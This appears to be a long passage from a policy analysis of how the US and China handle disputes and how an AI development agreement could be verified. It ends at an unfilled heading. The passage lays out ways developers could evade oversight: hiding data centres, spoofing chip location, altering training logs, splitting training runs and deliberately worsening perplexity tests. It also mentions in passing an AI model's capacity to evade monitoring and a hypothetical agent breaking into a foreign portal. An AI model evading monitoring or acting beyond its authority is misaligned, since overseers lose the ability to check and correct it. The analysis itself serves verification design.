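| The accused government assesses the complaint | 10 working days from receipt |
| Designated officials from both sides try to resolve it | 21 days from receipt |
| The deputy trade representative and the vice minister try | 45 days from receipt |
| The US Trade Representative and a Chinese vice premier meet | 30 days from the complainant's request |
| The two sides consult on a response to the complainant's losses | None |
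| If they can't agree, the complainant responds alone | None |

A complainant could therefore have its top-level meeting by about day 75, when a 100-day training run would be three-quarters finished. In an urgent case, either top official can skip the lower levels and ask for a meeting within 30 days. If the two sides can't schedule one in time, the complainant can act without it. The Standing Consultative Commission of 1972 had no deadlines.

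After the accused government has assessed the complaint, the complainant makes the final judgment and can suspend one of its own obligations or take another measure it considers proportionate. If the accused government believes the complainant acted in good faith, it may not retaliate or challenge the measure. If it believes the complainant acted in bad faith, its remedy is to withdraw from the deal. A government that thinks a penalty was imposed in bad faith but wants to keep the deal has no good option, though it can ask for an urgent meeting before the penalty takes effect.

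*The U.S.-China Trade Deal Dispute Chapter* (2020), a commentary on a trade-law blog, questioned what the deal's dispute chapter added. It argued that the Trump administration already imposed tariffs whenever it disliked Chinese trade practices, and that China had little reason to react differently without a neutral ruling. That seems mostly right. The ban on retaliation was new, but it applied only if China accepted that the United States was acting in good faith.

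The two governments also reaffirmed their rights under the WTO, so either could still seek a neutral ruling if a breach of the deal also broke WTO rules. That was little help in enforcing China's most prominent promise, to buy set amounts of US exports, because WTO rules do not require such purchases.

### The missed purchases

China promised to buy $200 billion more American goods and services over 2020 and 2021 than it would have bought at its 2017 rate. The economist Chad Bown calculated in 2022 that it had bought 57% of the promised total, and so none of the extra $200 billion.

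China's shortfall was easy to measure, but it was harder to say whether the COVID-19 pandemic, which was spreading as the deal took effect, excused it. The deal required the two governments to consult if an unforeseeable event delayed either of them, but it gave nobody the power to decide whether the event excused the delay.

The American complaints office opened in February 2020 to monitor China's compliance, according to USTR (2020). Neither government announced a formal complaint about the purchases, but the deal keeps complaints confidential, so one could have gone unreported. American officials raised the shortfall in talks and kept most of the existing tariffs. In October 2025 the trade representative opened an investigation under American law, outside the deal's own procedure, into whether China had complied. Earlier that year the Chinese government had said that it had honoured the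 deal and that the United States had violated it, but no one has ruled on either side's accusation.

The United States may have held back because it already taxed most Chinese imports and had little to gain from restarting the tariff war. In any case, the right to respond alone did not make China buy the goods.

### Ships, aircraft and laboratories

In the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of January 1998, the US and Chinese defence ministries agreed to hold regular talks on safety at sea and in the air, normally with a yearly meeting and working groups in between. Officers from both sides discuss encounters between ships and aircraft but do not rule on who was at fault.

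The first serious test came on 1 April 2001, when an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and China detained the 24 American crew members for 11 days. Diplomats ended the standoff with a letter in which the American ambassador expressed regret. The officers did not hold a special meeting until that September, in Guam. The two governments never agreed on which pilot had caused the collision.

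The talks have been more useful for rules of conduct. In 2014 the defence ministries agreed on how ships should behave when they meet, and the following year they added rules for aircraft. They used the maritime talks to review how the rules were working. The officers found it easier to discuss procedures than blame, as the Soviet and American commissioners had in the 1970s.

Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend the maritime talks as a model for AI. They argue that the two governments can keep a dialogue going if the meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both see some value in it. The maritime talks were disrupted despite their narrow scope. In December 2020 Chinese officers stayed away from a scheduled meeting after a quarrel over the agenda. In August 2022 China cancelled the talks because Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US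 House of Representatives, had visited Taiwan. They did not resume until April 2024, and the officers met again in Shanghai and Hawaii in 2025. Either government could likewise suspend an AI dialogue over something unrelated to AI.

The 1979 science and technology agreement offers less guidance. The two governments renewed it in December 2024 for five years and narrowed it to basic research, excluding critical technologies such as AI. American officials said the renewal added a mechanism for resolving disputes. They described it as a way to raise problems with the other government, which would make it similar to the trade deal's consultations.

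### AI talks before 2026

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but the second round never took place. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons.

Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* blames the lapse mainly on staffing. Diplomats and White House officials ran the Geneva talks, and neither side brought an institution with both technical knowledge of advanced models and authority over them. The change of president in Washington was surely just as important. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* adds that China treated the talks as part of steadying the whole relationship, while the United States saw them as a specialised channel for managing risk.

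### The May summit in Beijing

President Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) lists what Washington considered the results of the visit. They include two new joint bodies, a Board of Trade to manage trade in "non-sensitive goods" and a Board of Investment to discuss investment. The list does not mention AI or how either board would handle a complaint.

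China's Foreign Ministry announced on 19 May that the two presidents had agreed to launch a government dialogue on AI. After the first summit, only China had put the dialogue in writing. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) compares the announcement with the Americans' spoken remarks. Trump told reporters that he and Xi had "talked about possibly working together for guardrails". Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, promised a protocol on best practices to keep AI models away from "non-state actors", such as criminals and terrorists.

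### The September summit in Washington

Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng discussed AI during trade talks in New York on 20 September, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Xi arrived in Washington three days later, and this time the two countries each published a commitment on AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' versions, which are nearly identical.

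| | American statement | Chinese statement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name | Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits of SI | Exchange views on risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | Agreed to establish one for SI incidents | Agreed to establish one for AI incidents |

"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the difference in names probably has no practical effect for now. It could matter if a later administration used the phrase in its usual sense, for systems far more capable than people. The undefined term "heavy" missile came to matter in a similar way in the 1970s. The more immediate gap is that neither statement defines an incident.

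The two governments also made separate announcements, and neither published a joint signed agreement on AI. The Chinese list, in People's Daily Online's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), includes a plan for the two militaries to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". The Board of Trade began work that week, according to Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). It covers non-sensitive goods, so it is unlikely to hear complaints about advanced chips or models.

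### The November talks in Shenzhen

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, and that they had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

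As Bessent described it, a government would use the channel to report trouble with its own models, which makes it a warning system. There is no evident way for one government to use it to accuse the other, and no stated duty to reply.

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific summit of 18–19 November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", while the Chinese account referred to keeping AI "always under human control", according to Thorbecke (2026) in *The AI arms race has a new front*. Bessent said the presidents had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, 2026) reported that no written statement released after the talks included that agreement. Neither side has explained how the agreement would work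 in practice, as Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

The AI dialogue appears to have produced no published result by early December. Officials may have agreed on more in private, but there is no public list of members, definition of an incident or schedule of meetings. The record of the year therefore consists of both texts and remarks.

| Point | Basis |
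| --- | --- |
| Board of Trade | American text in May, both governments' texts in September |
| AI dialogue | Chinese statement in May, both governments' texts in September |
| AI incident channel | Both governments' texts in September |
| Memorandum on military crisis communication | Chinese text, as a plan |
| Comparing tests of models before release | Bessent's prepared speech, as an expectation |
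| Keeping models from non-state actors | Bessent's interview |
| Humans in military decisions made with AI | Bessent's word |

### Who could speak for each government

Even a purely consultative body needs people who understand the evidence and can commit their governments. Asia Society doubts that either government can yet appoint an AI expert comparable to Sidney Graybeal, the missile analyst who led the American side in the 1970s.

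Most of the U.S. government's expertise in testing AI models is in the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a small Commerce Department office. The center cannot stop a company from releasing a model, and it relies on voluntary agreements for access to models. The White House pushed out the center's new director in April 2026 after four days. Treasury Secretary Bessent has influence with the president, but his department has little background in AI. In Beijing, several ministries share responsibility for AI, and none has clear authority to evaluate the riskiest models. Asia Society expects the two governments to need at least one or two years to build working channels.

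### How each government regards outside judges

In China's best-known encounter with an outside tribunal, the Philippines began an arbitration over the South China Sea in 2013 under the Law of the Sea Convention. China refused to take part, and when the arbitrators ruled largely for the Philippines in 2016, it declared the award null and void. The United States had responded similarly after the International Court of Justice decided in 1984 that it could hear Nicaragua's complaint about American support for rebels. It stopped taking part in the case and then withdrew its general acceptance of the court's jurisdiction.

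China has since backed mediation, leading the creation of the International Organization for Mediation, which opened in Hong Kong in 2025. The Chinese government says it prefers dialogue between equals on trade with the United States.

Chinese scholars writing about AI have been similarly cautious. Sun (2026), in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, argues that weak trust and the difficulty of verification make openness about strategic weapons unlikely soon. He would build on the existing principle of human control over nuclear weapons and initially leave harder questions of definition to unofficial expert talks. He suggests a shared way of classifying civilian AI risks that other countries could also accept, but does not propose a body to judge compliance. His Tsinghua University colleague Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite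 Mutual Distrust*, also favours practical cooperation alongside competition.

Some Chinese objections are specifically to American control. Under American rules of January 2026, advanced chips sold to China must first pass through the United States for testing. Fudan University reports Chinese worries that someone could tamper with the chips on the way, and suggests that accepting such terms would mean recognising Washington's authority over the supply chain. A neutral tester might partly answer these objections, though China would still have to trust the tester.

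### Consultation as a limit or a first step

The arrangements between the two governments support the pessimistic view that they accept nothing beyond consultation. Even the trade deal, which goes furthest, adds only deadlines and a right to retaliate.

The AI dialogue has no limits to oversee, so it looks more like the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 than the purely consultative commission they created in 1972. By then they had signed numerical limits, which gave the commissioners something to check. The more hopeful reading is that rivals usually start with consultation alone. Fifteen years after creating the commission, the American and Soviet governments agreed to let inspectors into each other's missile sites, although each government still judged the other's compliance for itself.

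The United States and China have sometimes accepted more than consultation. Both joined the WTO and the Chemical Weapons Convention, and China accepted binding arbitration with the European Union over patents. They did so under agreements with many members, where neither government had to grant the other a special right to judge it. Both may find it easier to accept outsiders under such agreements, at least on commercial questions.

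So far, no evidence from AI supports the hopeful reading. The case for it would be stronger if the two governments issued a joint text on AI that defined an incident, named the officials responsible and set a deadline for answering a complaint. They agreed on named offices and deadlines for soybeans and aircraft in 2020, so they know how to write such terms. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Florida in December.

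## Statistical evidence on dispute bodies

Famous cases are a poor guide to how dispute bodies usually perform, because complaints that officials settle quietly attract little attention. Several researchers have instead compared large numbers of agreements, clauses or rulings. Their results support narrower conclusions than they first appear to, mainly because governments choose which treaties to sign and which disputes to submit.

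### Which agreements provide for disputes

The political scientist Barbara Koremenos drew a random sample of agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security from the United Nations Treaty Series, where governments register them. In *If Only Half of International Agreements Have Dispute Resolution Provisions*, Koremenos (2007) reported that only about half had any provision for resolving disputes. In her later book, *The Continent of International Law*, the share was less than a third for environmental agreements and about twice that for human rights agreements.

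Koremenos argues that governments add dispute provisions when the problem calls for them. Some agreements only coordinate behaviour, and once two countries have settled on a common technical standard, neither gains by departing from it. Under other agreements, each side is tempted to cheat while its partner complies, or is unsure what its partner is doing. Koremenos found dispute provisions more often in these harder cases. To test the idea, Koremenos (2009) had one team of coders classify the problem behind each agreement and a separate team answer more than 500 questions about its design. This kept the coders from inferring the problem from the solution.

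Governments may decide that a binding procedure is not worth having, even where cheating is tempting. Guzman argues in *The Cost of Credibility* that a clause requiring one makes breaches less likely but leaves the parties jointly worse off when a breach happens anyway. Suppose a breach causes two states a joint loss of 50 points, and the clause cuts the chance of a breach from 30% to 20%. If the resulting proceedings add a loss of 40 points through damaged relations, the expected joint loss rises from 15 points (0.3 × 50) to 18 (0.2 × 90). If they add only 20, it falls to 14 (0.2 × 70) and the clause is worth having.

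The main weakness of Koremenos's evidence is that it covers only what governments wrote, not what they did afterwards. The Chemical Weapons Convention would count as having a strong procedure for challenge inspections, though no government is known to have requested such an inspection. The sample also leaves out political arrangements that governments never register as treaties, such as the 2015 Iran deal.

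### Who inspects whom

The Uppsala figures from Andersson Sundén and colleagues also describe treaty texts, from 1959 to 2015. The figures are 95% for mutual inspection in bilateral treaties and 47.4% for institutional inspectors in multilateral ones.

*Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, 2026), by a second team using the same data, gives some of the underlying counts. The parties inspected each other under 58 of the 61 bilateral mechanisms. The paper's percentages imply that they also did so under about 20 of the 38 multilateral mechanisms, so mutual inspection was slightly more common than institutional inspection even in the multilateral group.

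These are counts of mechanisms, and a treaty has about three on average. The first team counts 33 treaties and the second 31 agreements. The United States and the Soviet Union or Russia signed many of the best-known bilateral treaties, so the 95% probably reflects the habits of those governments more than a general rule about rivals.

Chennery and colleagues also found that institutions were responsible for 9 of the 13 challenge verifications, although they handled only 21% of all mechanisms. The researchers think this suggests that an institution's credibility matters most when states distrust each other. That may be true, but challenge provisions are concentrated in multilateral treaties, which are more likely to have an institution anyway.

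One of the Uppsala findings is a misleading guide to treaties in general. Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that all ten clauses in the dataset against interfering with national technical means, and all seven bans on concealment, are in bilateral treaties, but two multilateral treaties from the same period also contain such clauses. Article IV of the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), which has not entered into force, prohibits parties from interfering with one another's national technical means. Article XV of the 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which limited tanks, artillery and aircraft, prohibits both interference and concealment that impedes monitoring by those means, with an exception for normal training, maintenance and operations.

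The dataset may have omitted these clauses or coded them differently. Either way, a multilateral AI treaty that protected satellite monitoring would be less novel than Andersson Sundén and colleagues suggest, and its drafters could copy existing wording.

The evidence is also getting old. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), the Uppsala research centre behind the database, counts 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s.

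### Binding settlement and selection bias

In a 2007 article, the political scientists Sara Mitchell and Paul Hensel studied attempts to settle claims over territory, rivers and sea areas, mainly in the Americas and Western Europe since 1816, and whether governments carried out the resulting agreements. Governments were more likely to carry out a settlement when it came from binding arbitration or a court than when they had negotiated it themselves or had only non-binding help.

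This is some of the most direct evidence for binding procedures, but it may suffer from selection bias. Both governments usually have to consent before an outsider can make a binding decision, and they may consent mostly when they could accept losing. The disputes that reach arbitrators would then already differ from the others.

Suppose governments have 200 disputes, half easy and half hard. They carry out the result in 90% of the easy disputes and 20% of the hard ones, whoever handles them. If they send most of the easy disputes to a tribunal and keep most of the hard ones for direct talks, the tribunal can have a much higher compliance rate even though it makes no difference to compliance.

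| | Tribunal | Direct talks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy disputes | 90, with 81 carried out | 10, with 9 carried out |
| Hard disputes | 10, with 2 carried out | 90, with 18 carried out |
| Overall success rate | 83% | 27% |

The tribunal appears to be three times as successful as direct talks, but its 83% success rate is a very poor guide to hard disputes, where it succeeds only one time in five.

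Selection can also make a good tribunal look bad. Suppose a better tribunal doubled the success rate in hard disputes to 40%, and governments settled the easy ones beforehand because they could predict its rulings. Only hard disputes would reach judgment, so its recorded success rate would be 40%, less than half that of the tribunal that achieved nothing.

The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) found that tougher inspection has not reduced membership of arms control treaties. This finding has the same problem, because negotiators may have written tough rules only where they expected enough states to accept them.

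### Managing breaches or punishing them

In the early 1990s the legal scholars Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes argued that governments mostly keep their agreements, for reasons that have little to do with punishment. They said that governments that fall short usually do so because of ambiguous texts, a lack of money or administrative capacity, or social and economic changes they cannot control. They therefore recommended better dispute procedures, technical and financial help, and more openness about each party's actions. They thought sanctions were costly, worked mainly against weak states, and could set off rounds of retaliation over minor breaches.

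In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (1996), Downs, Rocke and Barsoom accepted that compliance was generally good but rejected the inference that enforcement matters little. They compared this reasoning to that of a school official who cuts an orchestra's rehearsals, counts wrong notes at concerts, and concludes that rehearsals are unnecessary because the number has not risen. The orchestra may have switched to easier music. Governments likewise choose which treaties to sign, and they rarely spend years negotiating one they expect to break.

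The official did not measure difficulty. For treaties, Downs and colleagues propose measuring depth, or how far an agreement makes governments depart from what they would have done without it. For example, if an agreement set a FLOP limit above the size of any training run either side had planned, both sides would comply perfectly without changing their plans.

A model of tariffs illustrates why the depth of cuts matters. Two countries with tariffs of 100% agree to equal cuts. Each could gain for a while by raising its tariff again while the other kept its own low. As the cuts get deeper, the gain from cheating grows faster than the benefits of the treaty. The only deterrent is that the other country will then suspend the treaty.

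In their example, a two-period suspension is enough to protect a 5% cut. Deeper cuts require longer suspensions. Even the threat of ending the treaty for good can support a cut of only about 37%, if governments value each period 5% less than the one before. The figures depend on the model's assumptions, but more generally, mild responses can work well for shallow agreements and fail for more demanding ones.

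A government that cheats must also lose at least as much from the punishment as it gained by cheating. WTO retaliation is tied to the harm the cheating caused, so it could be too weak to deter a government whose gain is larger.

A treaty's depth is hard to measure, as Downs and colleagues admit, because measuring it means estimating what would have happened without the treaty. The Soviet Union mostly kept to the 1972 launcher limits, but no outsider could say how many launchers it would otherwise have built.

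Both accounts fit some of the nuclear commissions' cases. The SS-19 dispute came from an undefined word, so talking was a sensible response. The Krasnoyarsk radar and the 9M729 look like deliberate choices, and years of meetings alone did not reverse either. Governments have moved towards the Chayeses' approach. Columbia SIPA's *Generating Compliance with Multilateral Treaties* reports that non-compliance procedures have spread from environmental agreements to trade, disarmament and other fields, and that the environmental ones now focus more on helping states comply. This shows what governments prefer, which might be the shallow cooperation that Downs and colleagues described.

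### Dependent and independent tribunals

Posner and Yoo (2005), in *Judicial Independence in International Tribunals*, challenged the common belief that international judges work best when governments cannot influence them. Unlike domestic courts, international judges have no police to enforce their judgments, so a losing government will comply only if it prefers the ruling to a continued dispute. Arbitrators whom the two sides have chosen for one case, and who hope for more work, have a reason to make rulings that both sides would accept. Permanent judges are freer to follow their own ideals or the interests of other states.

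One study gave each dispute body one point for each of five features: jurisdiction that a state cannot refuse case by case, no right for a state to have a judge of its own nationality, permanence, fixed terms for judges, and a right for other states to intervene. It then compared the scores with how often states used each body and how often they complied with its decisions.

| Body | Independence (0–5) | Full compliance |
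| --- | --- | --- |
| Arbitration for a single dispute | 0 | 44–94% |
| Trade panels before the WTO | 0 | 38% |
| International Court of Justice, jurisdiction over a specific dispute or treaty | 2 | 72% |
| Inter-American Court of Human Rights | 3 | 4% |
| International Court of Justice, compulsory jurisdiction | 4 | 40% |
| European Court of Human Rights | 4 | 80% |
| European Court of Justice | 4 | 82% |
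| WTO | 5 | 66% |

Estimates of compliance with arbitration rulings range widely because the records are incomplete. The source for 467 arbitrations between 1794 and 1989 records whether the loser complied in only 220 of them. The loser complied in 206 of those 220 cases, or 94%, but the rate across all 467 would be 44% if the loser did not comply in any of the unrecorded cases.

The table as a whole does not show that dependent bodies work better. Posner and Yoo reach their conclusion by excluding the two European courts, which they say operate within a political community that the rest of the world lacks, and by comparing the WTO only with the system it replaced. They also rate the old trade panels as effective and the International Court's compulsory jurisdiction as ineffective, although the compliance figures are almost the same. The two differ mainly in usage, with about six cases a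 year for the panels and one every two years for the Court, which may only mean that governments often have disputes about trade.

Posner and Yoo compared compliance with trade rulings in favour of the complainant. The loser complied fully in 73% of 41 WTO cases and 54% of 68 GATT cases from 1980 to 1994. Posner and Yoo call the difference statistically insignificant, which is correct by the usual test, but with so few cases it is weak evidence that the two systems performed equally well. They acknowledge that, because of selection effects, their data may support only their more modest claim that nobody has shown independent tribunals to be more effective.

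Helfer and Slaughter (2005) replied in *Why States Create International Tribunals* that the sample left out at least fifteen other courts, all fairly independent on the same scale. Governments had kept creating such courts and using them more, which would be strange if independence were so harmful. By one count, international tribunals had heard more than 80% of all their cases in the thirteen years to 2002. However, much of the growth came from the two European courts, so it is weaker evidence of what rival states would accept.

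They also pointed out that the payment record of the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal, one of Posner and Yoo's best examples, resulted from its security account and not from how its judges were chosen.

Their own theory is that governments want "constrained independence". A government makes its promises more believable by accepting judges it cannot control, then limits the risk through precise drafting, reservations and the rules for choosing judges. They concede that dependent tribunals may work just as well in disputes between two states, because each can retaliate directly and so has less need of judges to make its promises believable. Most arms control between rivals is of this kind, as an AI agreement between only the United States and China would be.

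The collapse of the WTO's Appellate Body partly supports both sides. The United States complained that the body invented obligations, which is close to what Posner and Yoo predicted. But many governments then joined the interim appeal arrangement, so they evidently still wanted binding appeals.

Dunoff and Pollack (2017), in *Judicial Trilemma*, draw on interviews with judges to argue that a court can fully have at most two of three things: independence, accountability to governments through reappointment, and published individual votes. A judge who needs a government's support for a second term has reason to be careful about voting against it if votes are public. A commission whose members serve a single term can therefore publish how each one voted, while one that allows reappointment would protect its members better by issuing unsigned findings.

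## What AI disputes would be about and what could prove a violation

A dispute body with good rules on appointments and voting still has to find out what happened. Under an agreement limiting AI development, governments would probably bring five kinds of complaint. The examples in the table are hypothetical, except for the last.

| Complaint | Example | Could a neutral expert decide it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
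| Undeclared chips or data centres | A satellite photographs an undeclared hall with its own electrical substation | Yes, with access to the building |
| A training run over a limit | A developer reports 8 × 10^25 FLOP under a limit of 10^26, and the other government estimates more | Yes, if the text says how to count and the expert can check the logs |
| Forbidden research | A laboratory calls its experiments safety work, and a former employee says they were meant to make models stronger | In part, since much depends on purpose |
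| The meaning of terms | A developer trains one model in two stages and counts each stage separately | Only the technical facts |
| Harm by an AI agent abroad | An American company's agent breaks into an Australian government portal | What the agent did, but not who must answer for it |

### Undeclared chips and data centres

Satellite images can reveal a large site by its power lines and cooling equipment, and data on its electricity supply show the maximum number of chips it could run. Neither shows what the chips are doing, or even whether they are AI chips, since a cryptocurrency mine can look much the same from above.

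Outsiders can estimate the computing capacity of large data centres that nobody is hiding. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. A government hiding a site would presumably make such estimates much harder, for example by putting it in an old factory that already draws a lot of power.

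*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes tracking chips instead of searching for secret buildings. The supply chain for advanced chips is narrow enough to monitor. Inspectors would count chips at the factory or in declared data centres, then use cameras to check that none are removed.

Chips might also report their own location. A server at a known place sends a chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key. Light covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond and no signal travels faster, so a chip whose reply comes back within two milliseconds is at most 300 kilometres away. But anyone who extracts the key can have another machine answer in the chip's place.

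Chip records are weakest for chips sold before the records began. Gaps can also arise without any wrongdoing by the government concerned. If 5,000 chips are missing, a smuggler may have taken them without the government's knowledge, or a company may have scrapped them without properly recording it.

A neutral expert could settle whether a particular hall contains AI chips by going in and counting them, but could not prove that there are no others elsewhere. This limit matters more as developers get better at distributed training, in which separate sites work on one model. Scher and Thiergart warn that several groups of about 5,000 chips might together carry out a large training run, so inspectors may have to watch fairly small data centres.

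### Training runs over a limit

An expert converts a chip count into FLOP by multiplying the number of chips by their top speed, the running time in seconds, and the share of top speed they reach, which engineers call utilisation. Utilisation is always well below 100% in large runs, partly because chips wait for data from one another.

Suppose inspectors find 20,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second, and the chips have been training a model for 120 days, or 10,368,000 seconds. At full speed they would have performed about 2.07 × 10^26 FLOP.

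| Utilisation | Size of the run | Against a limit of 10^26 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP | Under |
| 40% | 8.3 × 10^25 FLOP | Under |
| 50% | 1.04 × 10^26 FLOP | Over |

Both governments could agree on the chips and the dates and still disagree about whether there was a breach, partly because the type of arithmetic matters. Many chips do about twice as many operations a second with 8-bit numbers as with more precise 16-bit ones, so an agreement that sets a limit in FLOP has to specify whether the two count equally.

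The expert would need the training logs, which record when the chips ran, how much data they processed and how the model improved. The developer writes these logs and could alter them, so it helps to have a second way to estimate the computation used. For the most common type of model, training takes roughly six operations per parameter (one of the numbers in the weights) for each token, or fragment of text. A model with 400 billion parameters and 35 trillion tokens of training data would need about 8.4 × 10^25 FLOP, which fits the 40% row. If the total calculated from the logs were half that, the expert would have good reason to ask more questions.

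Governments without access to the logs have to estimate how much computation a developer used, and recent experience suggests that their estimates would be too high. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, wrote in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that public estimates of the computation used to train them had typically been too high. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. An accuser relying on outside estimates could therefore accuse an efficient developer of a breach that never happened.

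The same disclosure raises doubts about the limit. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic founder, said that a threshold of 10^26 FLOP can miss very capable models, and that since June the company has recommended 10^25 for regulating large developers (IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026)). A 120-day run at 40% utilisation would need about 24,000 of the chips in the example to reach 10^26 FLOP, and about 2,400 to reach 10^25. A lower limit would catch more very capable models but give inspectors many more sites to watch.

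In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a pseudonymous forum writer called the disclosure really bad news for agreements that depend on monitoring computation, because clusters too small to monitor may soon be enough to train dangerous models. One reply pointed out that the claim was about "most" models, so the strongest ones may have used more computation. That correction is fair, but the worry remains because better algorithms keep reducing the computation needed for a given ability.

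### Perplexity as a measure

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, proposed measuring the model as well as the computation. He suggested that developers adopt common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until they were better at understanding and monitoring AI.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. If it always gave the correct token a probability of one in eight, its perplexity would be 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. Researchers often use the logarithm of this number, called loss. They measure it after the first stage of training, in which the model learns from large amounts of text, and before reinforcement learning, in which developers reward it for good answers.

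Unlike a FLOP limit, a limit on perplexity would cover a developer who gets a better model from the same chips. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers perplexity a good candidate for one of several measures.

According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Kaplan welcomed the idea but had three objections. The first is that perplexity does not reflect the effects of reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of overall ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit would have stopped the weaker model first. The second objection is that a developer could make perplexity look worse with almost no effort and without weakening the model. The third is that a limit on the first stage of training would push companies to do more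 reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce unintended behavior.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example of the second problem. A model that never produced the letter Z would have infinite perplexity on ordinary text, yet it could still be highly capable. They think auditors would catch anything so crude by reading the code and training data, and by briefly retraining the model to bring out hidden abilities. Harder cases might have no clear answer, because a developer could have good engineering reasons for changing how its model divides text into tokens or for training it to predict several tokens at once.

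A neutral expert would find it easier to run the measurement than to judge whether a poor result was genuine, because the developer would want to do badly on the test. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could readily prepare a shared set of test texts. They would still welcome the limit if a reasonable third party adjudicated it, but they note that Pachocki's proposal does not name one. Kaplan would add measures of the finished model's abilities, its capacity to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research. His first objection seems enough to rule out perplexity as the only limit.

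### Forbidden research

An agreement might ban research that makes models more capable while allowing safety research and ordinary commercial use. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how a company could show that it had cut back on capabilities research. The company would log every job on its chips, with the chip-hours used, the person responsible, and the code and data. Staff and AI systems would sort the jobs into categories, and the company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, for an outside auditor to check. In one of the paper's examples, 64% of computing capacity goes to capabilities research, 19% to serving customers and 4% to other research, while 7% is idle. The rest goes to screening for misuse and to customer use that feeds back into training.

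It is hard to decide what belongs in the first category. Dean and Larsen include anything that makes models more capable, even if it also makes them safer, and they admit they can't give a precise definition. Under their rule, an auditor wouldn't have to judge motives. But the rule would also restrict much safety research, so laboratories would have a strong incentive to describe their experiments differently.

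They argue that, with extra safeguards, auditors could keep the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat. That would be accurate enough to confirm a cut in capabilities research from 66% of computation to 20%, the sort of change they have in mind. But a 6% error would be much too large for checking compliance with a FLOP limit. In a company with a million chips like those in the earlier example, 6% is 60,000 chips, enough for a run of 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP in 120 days. And some important ideas may need only small experiments that would hardly show up in the totals.

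Employees usually know what an experiment is for, which makes interviews and whistleblowers more useful here than in the other disputes. Interviewers can question people separately and compare their accounts. Baker and colleagues consider both methods relatively simple and well precedented, but are unsure how well the methods would work, because that depends on how many people know about a violation, how loyal those people are and how well they lie. A former employee may also have a grudge, and a current one may fear the government.

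A neutral expert could establish which experiments a laboratory had run and whether the code matched the laboratory's description of them, but deciding whether their purpose was forbidden is closer to a judge's work.

### Training or use, one run or several

Developers now create much of their training data by running existing models. A model attempts millions of problems, and the developers train the next version on the best answers. In reinforcement learning, running and training alternate, as the model produces answers and the training algorithm then adjusts its weights according to how good they were. A rule that limits "training" but not "use" would encourage developers to report the generation of answers as use.

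Parties could just as easily dispute the number of runs. Suppose a developer trains a model with 6 × 10^25 FLOP, saves the weights, and a month later continues from them with another 6 × 10^25. Each stage is below a limit of 10^26, but together they total 1.2 × 10^26. The developer could truthfully say that it had stopped, tested the model and begun a new project.

An expert can report how much computation each stage took and whether the second started from the first one's weights, but the agreement has to define whether the two stages count as one run. Without that definition, an engineer asked to decide would be making law, which is what Pakistan complained Lafitte had done in his Baglihar decision.

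Drafters could count all the computation that contributed to a model's weights, including the computation used to generate its training data. They would then have to decide how far back to count, because the public internet now includes a lot of text written by other companies' models.

### Harm by an AI agent abroad

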